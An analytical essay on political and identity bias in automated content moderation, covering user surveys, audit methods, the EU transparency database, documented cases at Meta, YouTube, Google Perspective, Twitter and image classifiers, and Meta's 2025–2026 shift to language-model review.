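In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 Americans whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The table shows the share who said yes.

| Respondents | Content removed | Account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
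| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |

Black respondents also reported losing accounts more often than white respondents (16% versus 10%), but the two groups did not differ detectably in content removals. The very conservative group had only 29 people, too few for a firm conclusion.

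In a second survey, 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black described content that platforms had removed. Among conservatives, 20% mentioned losing clearly false content, compared with 3% of each of the other two groups. Among transgender respondents, 21% described posts, such as educational images of surgery, that a platform had removed as "adult" even though they seemed to follow its rules. Among Black respondents, 11% mentioned losing posts about racism or racial justice. Between 21% and 24% of each group mentioned losing political content. Haimson and colleagues conclude that platforms mostly removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, while transgender and Black users more often lost posts that were permitted or fell into a grey area.

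The researchers never saw the posts. They relied on users' own descriptions, which users had a reason to make favorable. Their question also left out removals that users accepted, so a group that contests more removals would appear to have more posts removed.

The conclusion also depends on the researchers' own view of harm. They state that they are all politically liberal and that they put the concerns of oppressed groups first. One respondent had posted "Men are trash" about their own sexual assault, and another had posted that he hated LGBT people. Haimson and colleagues treat attacks on dominant groups, such as men, as a grey area because of the imbalance of power, but they treat the post about LGBT people as hate speech. Waldron's argument could support that distinction. Under a literal reading of a ban on attacking people for their gender or sexuality, both posts would be violations.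 Posts criticising a dominant group came up in 15% of transgender respondents' answers, so counting them as violations would weaken the contrast with conservatives. It wouldn't affect the surgery images, because Facebook's rules explicitly allow nudity in that context, which makes removing them a mistake by the platform's own standard.

### Testing a system directly

Swapping the group named in a post, as Fasching and Lelkes did, isolates the effect of the name. But the test only shows bias if the two posts ought to get the same verdict, and Haimson and colleagues would deny that posts about men and posts about transgender people should. An auditor can turn "Progressives are poisoning our schools" into an attack on conservatives, but some posts, such as one saying that trans women are men, have no obvious counterpart. The test sentences may also be a poor sample of what people post.

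Auditors can instead compare real posts that are alike except for their politics. Haimson and colleagues describe two studies of YouTube comments that took roughly this approach. YouTube moderated comments more heavily under right-leaning videos, but the researchers attributed this to higher levels of misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship, and found no political difference after accounting for them. However, someone has to label the hate speech and misinformation first. If those labels have the same political bias as the platform's moderation, adjusting for them will make a biased system look fair.

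A politically balanced panel can supply the labels, but if it judges only removed posts, it measures only precision, which on the even-handed platform is 72% for group A and 45% for group B. An auditor who relied on precision alone would wrongly conclude that the classifier is worse at classifying group B's posts. To compare false-alarm rates and recall, the panel also has to judge posts that stayed up, few of which break the rules. On the even-handed platform, only 40 of group B's 9,644 remaining posts do, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four violations. A reliable estimate of recall would take many thousands of judgments, unless the platform helped the auditor find borderline posts.

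A panel's answers also depend on the question it is asked. Asking members whether a post breaks the platform's policy tests enforcement but will miss a slanted rule. Asking whether the post should come down compares the rule with the members' own opinions. A panel with equal numbers from each party may split evenly on the most disputed posts, leaving the few members who cross party lines to decide them. It could also have very few members of the minority that a post attacks.

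An auditor can compare several systems on the same posts without a panel. When two systems disagree, at least one departs from the auditor's preferred standard, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence of neutrality, because models trained on similar web pages may share a slant.

Comparing whole platforms is even less informative. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite a finding that TikTok takes nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, which could reflect stricter rules, different users or different ways of counting. What users post does vary by platform. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than ten million posts on seven platforms and found that people shared lower-quality news more on the right-leaning ones.

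### What platforms disclose

Official disclosures do not solve the problem of access. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database run by the European Commission, but the database leaves out the post itself. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) defends this omission as necessary because a large-scale transparency database must exclude personal data. Without seeing a post, nobody outside the company can check whether it broke a rule or which political side it favoured.

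The categories don't supply the missing information. A platform has to choose one of 17, and three of these are catch-alls. Ranucci and colleagues point out that the catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms has its own subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Two companies could remove the same post and file it under different headings, so if one seemed to remove more hate speech, the difference might only be in how they categorized posts.

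*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful the database is in practice, using 1.58 billion decisions by eight platforms from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. On average, the platforms filed 41% of their latest decisions under a catch-all category, compared with 43% a year earlier. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that could have added detail.

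Some entries can't be right. On a single day, TikTok recorded more than 12,000 posts as moderated before they were published. X reported making 99% of its decisions manually and acting with no delay, though its main target was synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard to find manually at that scale.

The platforms' risk reports described special measures for the election, but Tessa and colleagues found almost no sign of them in the data. The one clear exception was a surge in September, when LinkedIn removed comments from July that contained election misinformation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other platforms had done little or whether the database didn't show what they did. Political bias would be even harder to find in these records, because they have no field for a post's political outlook.

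The database can't reliably separate AI decisions from human ones either. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

Researchers used to get around such gaps by collecting posts themselves. This has become harder because Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and X raised its fees for data (Iyer, 2024, *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*).

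### Every audit needs a definition of harm

Even with full access to the posts, an auditor would still have to decide which ones are harmful, which is the original dispute. Suppose 300 of group A's 600 violations on the even-handed platform are posts like "Send every one of them home", and the classifier removed 240 of those 300. Two auditors examine the same 20,000 posts and the same removals, and disagree only about whether a demand for deportation is an attack on immigrants or a political opinion.

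| Auditor's view of the deportation posts | False-alarm rate, group A | False-alarm rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, so forbidden | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Opinion, so permitted | 4.4% | 2.0% |

The auditor who counts the posts as attacks finds equal treatment, while the auditor who counts them as opinions finds that the platform wrongly removes group A's permitted posts more than twice as often as group B's. Both calculations are correct, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow the disagreement. The fairness theorems can't be used to decide which auditor is right, because they assume that the correct answer for each case is already known. For COMPAS, researchers had a record of whether each defendant reoffended, but no later event reveals whether a post was harmful.

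Judging moderation by the platform's own policy avoids the dispute over what counts as harm only by accepting the platform's definition. Using a politically balanced panel replaces that definition with a compromise between today's voters, which may be fairer but is still a chosen definition of harm.

An audit is most convincing when its result holds under different definitions, especially one that the other side prefers. The *Nature* study is hard to dismiss partly because the gap in news quality remained when only Republicans rated the sites. If some posts break the rules under one definition but not another, an auditor can publish the error rates under each definition and identify the posts that cause the difference. In the example, that would narrow a general accusation of bias to a disagreement about 300 demands for deportation.

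## Documented cases of skewed automated moderation, 2017 to 2024

Outsiders lack the data for a full audit, so they have learned about slanted moderation on real platforms mainly from leaks, lawsuits, journalists' experiments and company-commissioned reviews. In six disputes, there is enough of this evidence to support a judgment about the cause.

### Meta in Arabic and Hebrew

Meta's policy on dangerous organisations bans praise or support for the groups on its list. Human Rights Watch reports that Meta keeps the list private, bases much of it on American lists of terrorist organisations, and removes posts when the user's intent is unclear. The list includes Hamas, which governed Gaza when the dispute began. A user in Gaza who praised local officials for repairing a water main could therefore break the rule, while an Israeli who praised the Israeli government could not.

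In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into an eleven-day war. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The number of cases to review rose as much as tenfold on peak days. An employee of a Meta contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, which blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa that people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque. These details come from a 2022 review by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which Meta hired after its Oversight Board asked for an independent examination.

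The most quoted figure in the dispute comes from internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. According to *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, one report found that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. EFF gives the same figure but attributes the mistakes to Facebook's algorithms. Both accounts could be partly right, because reviewers' decisions train the classifiers, and BSR thought the classifiers probably reproduced the reviewers' errors.

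The 77% figure probably means that 77% of the terrorism flags in some sample were wrong, which is a precision of 23%. It is very unlikely to be a false-alarm rate, because Facebook would then have flagged about three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. According to the leaked documents, Facebook was also wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed.

BSR saw Meta's internal data and found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. It found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias, which it defined as policies and processes that look neutral but affect some people differently. That definition could include a disparity with an innocent cause, and BSR acknowledged that it had no data on how often posts in each language break the rules. Its better evidence is of specific faults. Meta had no Hebrew classifier and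 may have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. MPR News reports that most of the moderators were Moroccan.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, hateful comments surged on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, 2023) reported that managers made the automatic filters stricter across the region, then stricter again only in the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Journal's figures, reported that Meta lowered the filters' threshold from 80% to 40% in the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians.

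If thresholds are set by weighing the harm of each kind of error, a threshold of 80% treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 40% treats a miss as one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and 25% treats it as three times as bad. If the classifier was calibrated and scored 1,000 comments at 30%, about 300 of them broke the rules. Meta would have suppressed all 1,000 if they came from the West Bank and none if they came from Tel Aviv.

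A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. On that account, Meta was trying to leave equal amounts of abuse visible in each place, even though this meant treating equally suspicious comments differently. As a result, Palestinians who had broken no rule were more likely to have their comments hidden. A lower threshold could also have compensated for a classifier that scored Palestinian Arabic too low, but Meta didn't offer that defence.

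By then Meta had built a Hebrew classifier but hadn't been using it on Instagram comments because the company didn't have enough data for it to work properly, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023), which quotes the Journal. Hebrew comments therefore escaped this check whatever the threshold. The Intercept also reviewed hidden comments that contained only emojis or hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Meta replied that it had no special policy for the Palestinian flag and hid it only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules.

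Meta lowered the thresholds for removing posts and told the Oversight Board that the changes covered content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 describes the effect on one video, which showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near a Gaza hospital. Software removed the video as graphic content, then rejected the user's appeal because it rated the video as very likely to break the rules. When Meta staff later reviewed the video, they couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, the supposed violation. They concluded that it should have stayed up behind a warning screen in any case because the user was raising awareness of the violence.

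Meta had lowered its removal thresholds to put safety first. The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can temporarily justify this, but not that safety justified removing evidence of possible war crimes, which people in the war zone may need for their own safety. Two months after the attack, Meta still hadn't restored the old thresholds. In a companion case, the Board overturned the removal of a post about Israeli hostages, so the stricter settings affected posts from both sides.

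Human Rights Watch reviewed 1,285 reports of censorship that users sent in by late November 2023 and judged that 1,050 of them showed wrongful suppression of peaceful posts. Of those posts, 1,049 supported Palestinians and one supported Israel. Instagram and Facebook had removed slogans such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam. They had also removed a photograph of a dead father holding his dead daughter as nudity, although both were clothed. In over 300 cases, the user couldn't appeal.

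The ratio of 1,049 to one is weak evidence of how unequal the removals were. Human Rights Watch had asked for cases in English, Arabic and Hebrew and from every viewpoint, but people chose whether to respond, and the organisation warned that its sample might not match the overall pattern. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because two clothed bodies don't violate a nudity rule under any interpretation. Meta replied that a thousand examples out of an enormous number of posts couldn't prove "systemic censorship", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors pro-Palestine voices on a global scale, HRW's report claims*. Complaints have continued, and The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) covers a report that lists 3,520 cases.

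Jewish groups have complained of the opposite fault. During the 2021 war, organisations that monitor antisemitism recorded posts that stayed up even though they clearly broke Meta's rules. BSR couldn't verify their data, but it thought the moderators knew too little about antisemitism and Meta had too few people who could read the smaller European languages some of it was written in. In October 2026 CyberWell, an Israeli group that reports antisemitism to Meta as a trusted partner, was still urging the company to bring subject and language experts into its AI moderation. Meta denies that loosening its rules in January 2025 caused a rise in antisemitic posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

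Both complaints can be true, since a poor classifier produces false alarms as well as misses. BSR recommended counting hate speech by the group it attacks, which could show how large each problem is, but Meta (2025) dropped the idea, citing limited resources. Meta reported carrying out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four it was already following before the review. Since November 2024, it has also sent Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to know the dialect.

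The most likely cause in 2021 was poor language coverage, combined with a written rule that restricts Palestinians' political speech more than Israelis'. The most likely cause in 2023 was the threshold.

### YouTube's treatment of LGBTQ videos

Restricted Mode is an optional YouTube filter, intended mainly for schools, libraries and parents, that hides videos on mature subjects. In March 2017 creators noticed that it was hiding LGBTQ videos with no sexual content, including coming-out stories. YouTube first replied that LGBTQ videos were available in the mode but that those on "more sensitive issues" might not be, then apologised. In April it announced that it had fixed an engineering fault and made 12 million more videos visible in the mode, hundreds of thousands of them LGBTQ. The size of the correction is good evidence that the filter had been hiding far more videos, on many subjects,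 than YouTube intended.

A second dispute concerned which YouTube videos could earn advertising revenue. After advertisers found their brands on extremist videos in 2017, YouTube gave them more control and limited advertising on sexual and "controversial" subjects. When a creator uploads a video, software first decides whether it can carry advertising. In 2019 three YouTubers tested how the software treated more than 15,000 words by uploading videos with those words in the titles. They reported that videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in the title could lose advertising, and that the same titles were approved when they replaced the word with "happy".

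YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ words that caused videos to lose advertising. The denial is consistent with the experiment, because a classifier can learn to penalise a word that nobody listed. But the test videos had little content apart from their titles, so the software may have given the titles more weight than it would for ordinary videos.

Several LGBTQ creators sued YouTube in August 2019, alleging that its algorithms discouraged words like "gay" and steered viewers and income away from their channels. A federal court dismissed the case in early 2021 without deciding whether the software was biased. The creators hadn't shown that YouTube acted on behalf of the government, as a First Amendment claim requires, and Section 230, a law that shields American platforms from many lawsuits over users' content, blocked other claims.

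The conservative video producer PragerU had made a similar complaint in 2017, after Restricted Mode hid dozens of its videos on subjects such as abortion and terrorism. An appeals court rejected its First Amendment claim in 2020, also because YouTube is a private company. A filter designed to avoid sensitive subjects will hide political argument from every side, and it is also unfair to LGBTQ creators if their identity itself counts as sensitive. The most likely cause is a vague written rule combined with training examples in which words like "gay" appeared too often in sexual or abusive material. The explanation about training examples is an inference, because YouTube hasn't published the data.

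### Perspective and drag performers

Google defines a toxic comment, for its Perspective tool, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective only supplies scores, and the website using it decides what to do with them.

In 2019 Gomes, Antonialli and Dias Oliva, of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, used Perspective, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of text, on about 114,000 tweets. The tweets came from 80 performers who had appeared on the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race* and from a comparison group that included Donald Trump and several white nationalists. The performers' average toxicity scores ranged from 16.7% to 37.8%, and the white nationalists' from 21.3% to 28.9%, so some performers scored higher than every white nationalist and others scored lower than all of them. The word "gay" on its own scored 76%.

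Drag performers often greet each other with mock insults, which Google's Perspective tool scored as toxic. It gave low toxicity scores to posts in which white nationalists argued politely that other races are inferior. Those low scores are partly consistent with Google's definition of toxicity, since a polite post isn't rude, whatever it advocates. A website that used Perspective to detect hatred would be using it for a purpose the definition doesn't cover.

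Google's researchers had already found a cause of the high toxicity scores given to identity words. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues reported that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in one of their training datasets but in only 0.5% of all comments. A model trained on such data learns to associate the word with abuse. Adding harmless text that contained the affected words reduced the bias. Google also said that Perspective should help human moderators rather than remove posts by itself. As in the dialect studies, the bias appears to have come from the labelled examples, and nothing suggests that anyone at Google preferred white nationalists to drag performers.

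Perspective is still running in early December 2026, shortly before its closure.

### Image classifiers and women's bodies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell software that rates how sexually suggestive a picture is. Platforms can use the ratings to remove or demote photographs, usually under a rule against sexual content that doesn't define what counts as suggestive. In February 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested several of these systems for The Guardian with hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising or undergoing medical examinations.

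The systems tended to rate pictures of women as more suggestive than pictures of men. Microsoft's gave a picture of women in underwear a 96% chance of being "racy" and a comparable picture of men 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute image showing how to examine a breast as probably sexually explicit. Mauro then photographed himself without a shirt, and the picture scored 22%. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%, even though the bra covered more of his chest.

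The bra experiment is the most informative, because it changed the clothing and kept the body the same. The software had apparently learned to associate women's underwear with sex. The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. After an hour, the women's picture had eight views and the men's had 655. Views vary a great deal for other reasons, so one pair of posts can't establish that LinkedIn demoted the women's picture because of its score.

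LinkedIn said it combines automation with human review and member reports. Amazon said its tool supplies labels and lets customers decide whether an image is appropriate. Neither answer explains why the scores differed.

Experts consulted by The Guardian blamed the people who labelled the training images. They are probably right, though the companies haven't published enough about their annotators to confirm it. Some platforms treat a bare female chest as nudity but not a bare male chest, so a classifier that distinguishes between them may be enforcing a written rule, but no such rule covers the breast examination or a man wearing a bra.

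### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook added several claims to the list of COVID-19 misinformation it removed, including the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". Reviewers can remove posts that make a listed claim, and software can look for copies and close variants. Facebook didn't publish separate figures for how many posts it removed for this claim or how many of those software found.

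The main evidence is Facebook's reversal on 26 May, when it announced that it would no longer remove the claim, citing continuing investigations and advice from health experts. Earlier that month, 18 scientists had written in *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained possible. On the day of Facebook's announcement, President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look into the question.

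In internal emails from July 2021 that a House committee later obtained, Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, asked why the company had been removing the claim instead of labelling or demoting it. A colleague replied that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and added, "We shouldn't have done it." This explanation differed from the public one.

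A natural virus can escape from a laboratory, so a laboratory accident doesn't imply a man-made virus. The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA have come to favour a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, but most American agencies judged in 2021 that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. The claim Facebook banned, that the virus was man-made, may therefore be literally false. Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled and to remove posts, the remedy that most restricts debate.

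The fault was in the written rule, so better software would not have helped. A classifier that recognised every such post would have silenced more people. The rule had a partisan effect because the claim was more popular on the American right, but the evidence suggests that Facebook was deferring to health authorities and officials, not trying to hurt conservatives.

### Conservative complaints about Twitter

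People at Twitter made the decisions that angered conservatives most. In October 2020 executives used a rule against hacked material to block links to a New York Post story about emails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic presidential candidate. The newspaper denied that the emails were hacked. Twitter changed the rule within days, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called the block a mistake. Executives also banned Donald Trump in January 2021, citing the risk of further violence after the Capitol riot.

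Internal Twitter records that Elon Musk gave to selected journalists in December 2022 showed that employees could put accounts on lists that limited their reach. One list kept Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed lockdowns, out of the trending topics. Twitter had denied "shadow banning", but it had defined the term narrowly, as hiding a person's posts from everyone else without telling that person. The journalists published mostly conservative examples and no overall count, so nobody can tell from the records whether employees listed more people on the right than on the left.

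Conservatives have a stronger case about Twitter's written rule, introduced in 2018, against deliberately misgendering transgender people. In March 2022 Twitter locked the account of the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, for calling Rachel Levine, a transgender official, its "Man of the Year". Someone who accepts Waldron's view of harm can defend the rule as protection for a vulnerable group. But many conservatives believe that sex can't change, and the rule restricted how they could express that belief about a named person.

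The best documented case dates from July 2018, when journalists noticed that Twitter's search box no longer suggested the names of some prominent Republicans. Twitter had used software to rank accounts by behaviour, including the behaviour of their followers. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, told Congress that September that the system had unfairly filtered 600,000 accounts, including those of some members of Congress, and that Twitter had corrected the problem. Twitter said that some Democrats were also affected. A system that judges politicians by their followers can hurt one party more, even if it uses no political information, if that party's accounts attract more trolls.

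Other evidence about Twitter's automation points in the opposite direction. In April 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported that, according to a Twitter employee, the company didn't use its aggressive anti-ISIS software against white supremacists because it might also have caught Republican politicians. Twitter disputed that account. In 2021 Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter researchers, found that Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. They studied promotion, not removal, so their finding doesn't rule out unfair bans.

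Differences in behaviour may partly explain the gap in suspensions between Trump and Biden supporters, and the data don't show which suspensions were automated. Twitter's rule on misgendering is clearer evidence of a slant than any known classifier it used.

### Sorting the cases by cause

One way to separate ideology from poor engineering is to ask whether perfect enforcement of the same rule would have removed the skew.

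| Case | Likeliest cause | Would perfect enforcement remove the skew? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021 | Language coverage and written rule | Only the part due to language |
| Meta, 2023 | Threshold | Yes, for hostile comments |
| YouTube | Labels and written rule | Only the part due to labels |
| Perspective | Labels | Mostly |
| Image classifiers | Labels | Unclear, as "racy" has no agreed definition |
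| Facebook, COVID-19 | Written rule | No |
| Twitter, search | Followers' behaviour, used in place of labels | Yes |
| Twitter, misgendering | Written rule | No |

Twitter's misgendering rule is the clearest example of ideology, because it took one side in a moral dispute. Meta's list of dangerous organisations also contains a political judgment, although much of the list comes from the American government. Facebook's COVID-19 rule deferred to authority more than it expressed a left-wing or right-wing view. TikTok's leaked guidelines against criticising governments also deferred to authority, but they protected officials rather than an official view of the facts.

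The missing Hebrew classifier, Perspective's scores and Twitter's search fault look like poor engineering with a political effect. The image classifiers are harder to categorize. They applied a skewed definition of harm that treated women's bodies as indecent. Nobody seems to have set that standard deliberately, and the classifiers probably learned it from the annotators' labels.

When Meta's managers set the 25% threshold, they knowingly accepted more false alarms from one population because they expected more abuse from it. On the available evidence, they did not act out of hostility to Palestinians. A more accurate classifier would have made their choice less harmful, but Meta had known since BSR's review that its Arabic classifiers were probably least reliable in the Palestinian dialect.

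## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

In the disputes of 2017 to 2024, the software was mostly classifiers and keyword filters, and people reviewed at least some of what it flagged. Since 2025, Meta has been handing that review over to language models.

### From first tests to half of reviews

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, published in May 2025, stated that language models trained on the company's rules were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", but did not name the areas. Meta was also using models to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule, so no moderator would see a violating post that was taken out by mistake.

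In December 2025 Meta was testing more advanced models and expected to move to them "over the next few years". Meta (2026) announced the rollout on 19 March and said it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta employs thousands of contract reviewers and didn't say how many would lose their work, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

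Meta promised to rely on a model only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would still write the policies, report crimes to the police and make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. The promise about appeals does not mention individual posts.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta disputes that motive and says its reason is quality. The figure of one half is presumably a share of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a human reviewer, not of all removals,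 since older software was already removing many posts without human review.

Accounts differ on when language models took over half of Meta's reviews. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, says by June 2026. Both cite the Financial Times, but Wallace's date fits Meta's statements much better. In December 2025, Meta was still testing its advanced models and planned to spend years introducing them, so it could hardly have given them half its reviews by then. The clearing of queues in 2025 may explain the earlier date.

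Another 90% figure appears in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025), which describes Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its internal risk assessments of new product features. Those assessments don't decide whether a post stays up.

### A change of model and its training data

Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work. By June 2026 it had told staff to switch to Muse Spark, its own model, launched in April, according to Fortune (2026). Meta says its Community Standards haven't changed, but the tests on Bluesky posts showed that two models can apply the same policy differently. Meta hasn't published a comparison of the two models' decisions.

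Heise reports that the training data included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These labels are probably more accurate than first decisions because a second reviewer has looked at each case. Appeals also contain many of the borderline posts and false alarms that are most useful for training a model.

Training a model on appeal decisions also leaves out many mistakes, because some users choose not to appeal and others, as Human Rights Watch found in 2023, can't. If one group appeals less often than another, the training data will contain fewer corrections of mistakes about that group. The model will also learn any slant the reviewers had, as it would from any labels.

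### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If both figures hold for the same posts, the models are better than people at telling forbidden posts from permitted ones, not simply stricter.

The figures are averages, though, and Meta hasn't said which test posts, languages or policies they cover. A model could be stricter about hate speech and more lenient about spam, and still do better on both measures overall. Meta lists violations caught separately, so "mistakes" probably means wrongful removals, but the company doesn't define the word.

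An average also doesn't show whether the mistakes now affect different people. In the invented figures below, both models make 13% fewer wrongful removals than human reviewers on the same set of posts.

| Reviewer | Wrongful removals, progressives | Wrongful removals, conservatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Model with even gains | 87 | 87 | 174 |
| Model with uneven gains | 40 | 134 | 174 |

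The second model wrongly removes 34% more posts by conservatives than human reviewers did, but Meta's headline figure would be the same for both models. The two columns could also be reversed, or could represent posts in English and Arabic.

Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. These tests therefore presumably count a decision as a mistake when it differs from how those reviewers read Meta's policy. Like Meta's precision figures, the tests can't detect a slant in the policy or in the reviewers' reading of it.

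The more detailed results Meta published in March 2026 hardly touch on politics. They cover stolen login details, fake celebrity accounts, fraudulent shops and sexual solicitation, where the models caught twice as many violations as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People mostly agree that these things are harmful, so good results there don't show much about how the models handle an argument over immigration. Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but that describes coverage, not accuracy. Accuracy figures for each language would be useful because Meta has made errors in Arabic and Hebrew before.

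Some published data support Meta. Precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% at the end of June 2026. On Facebook it rose only from just over 90% to about 91%. Meta had also been repairing its older classifiers and switching some of them off, so the language models may not account for all of the improvement.

Meta credits its language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from about 0.10% of views in late 2025 to about 0.07% in the spring of 2026. But Meta had announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that AI would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards. If similar models remove the posts and label the sample used to check for misses, the figures will leave out violations that both overlook. Who labels the sample matters, because Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes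 in how it trained its reviewers.

Meta's platforms are so large that even a small improvement in accuracy matters. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that the company counted over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If the 13% reduction applied to all of them, nearly seven million fewer posts would be removed by mistake each quarter. Software faults also have large effects at this scale. Late in 2025, a single bug briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms.

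### Warnings from staff

On 25 November 2026 The Guardian reported that Meta employees thought the change was going badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their account. The employees said the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff. One had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach a person who can help with a difficult case.

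Employees had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June, saying the rollout was too fast and Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected these claims. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports that some of those who spoke to The Guardian also said opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions. If a manager changes an instruction and a politician's posts disappear, the company can blame a technical error, and outsiders will find it hard to show otherwise.

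These employees are anonymous, and they have a reason to think badly of a system that is replacing their colleagues. But their account of the cuts is plausible. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* quotes a Reuters investigation into a plan to shrink many teams at the company by that much. The employees' remarks about languages also fit what researchers have found in other models. None of their published remarks describes a consistent bias against the left or the right.

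Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It repeated the 13% and 10% figures it gave in June, now describing them as the result of its "latest tests". Meta was moving staff from Gemini to Muse Spark around June, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe. The denial concerns motive, but a model can make more mistakes about one side's posts without anyone intending it.

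### The elections of autumn 2026

Meta's systems made several mistakes during election campaigns in October 2026. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It cited restrictions on sharing some of Lula's posts and an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!". Wallace cites a report in the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

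The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta denied any unequal treatment, blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures it was taking, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising account. United Nations human rights experts also asked Meta whether its systems had restricted one side (Morales, 2026, *UN Experts Question Meta on Brazil Vote*). Bolsonaro's campaign then complained of unfair treatment too.

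Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that Meta's explanation was less believable because the errors differed by candidate. That difference is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a few random faults would rarely fall evenly on two candidates. Prosecutors also told the court that Meta hadn't fully explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Lula won the election on 25 October, and by early November the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta.

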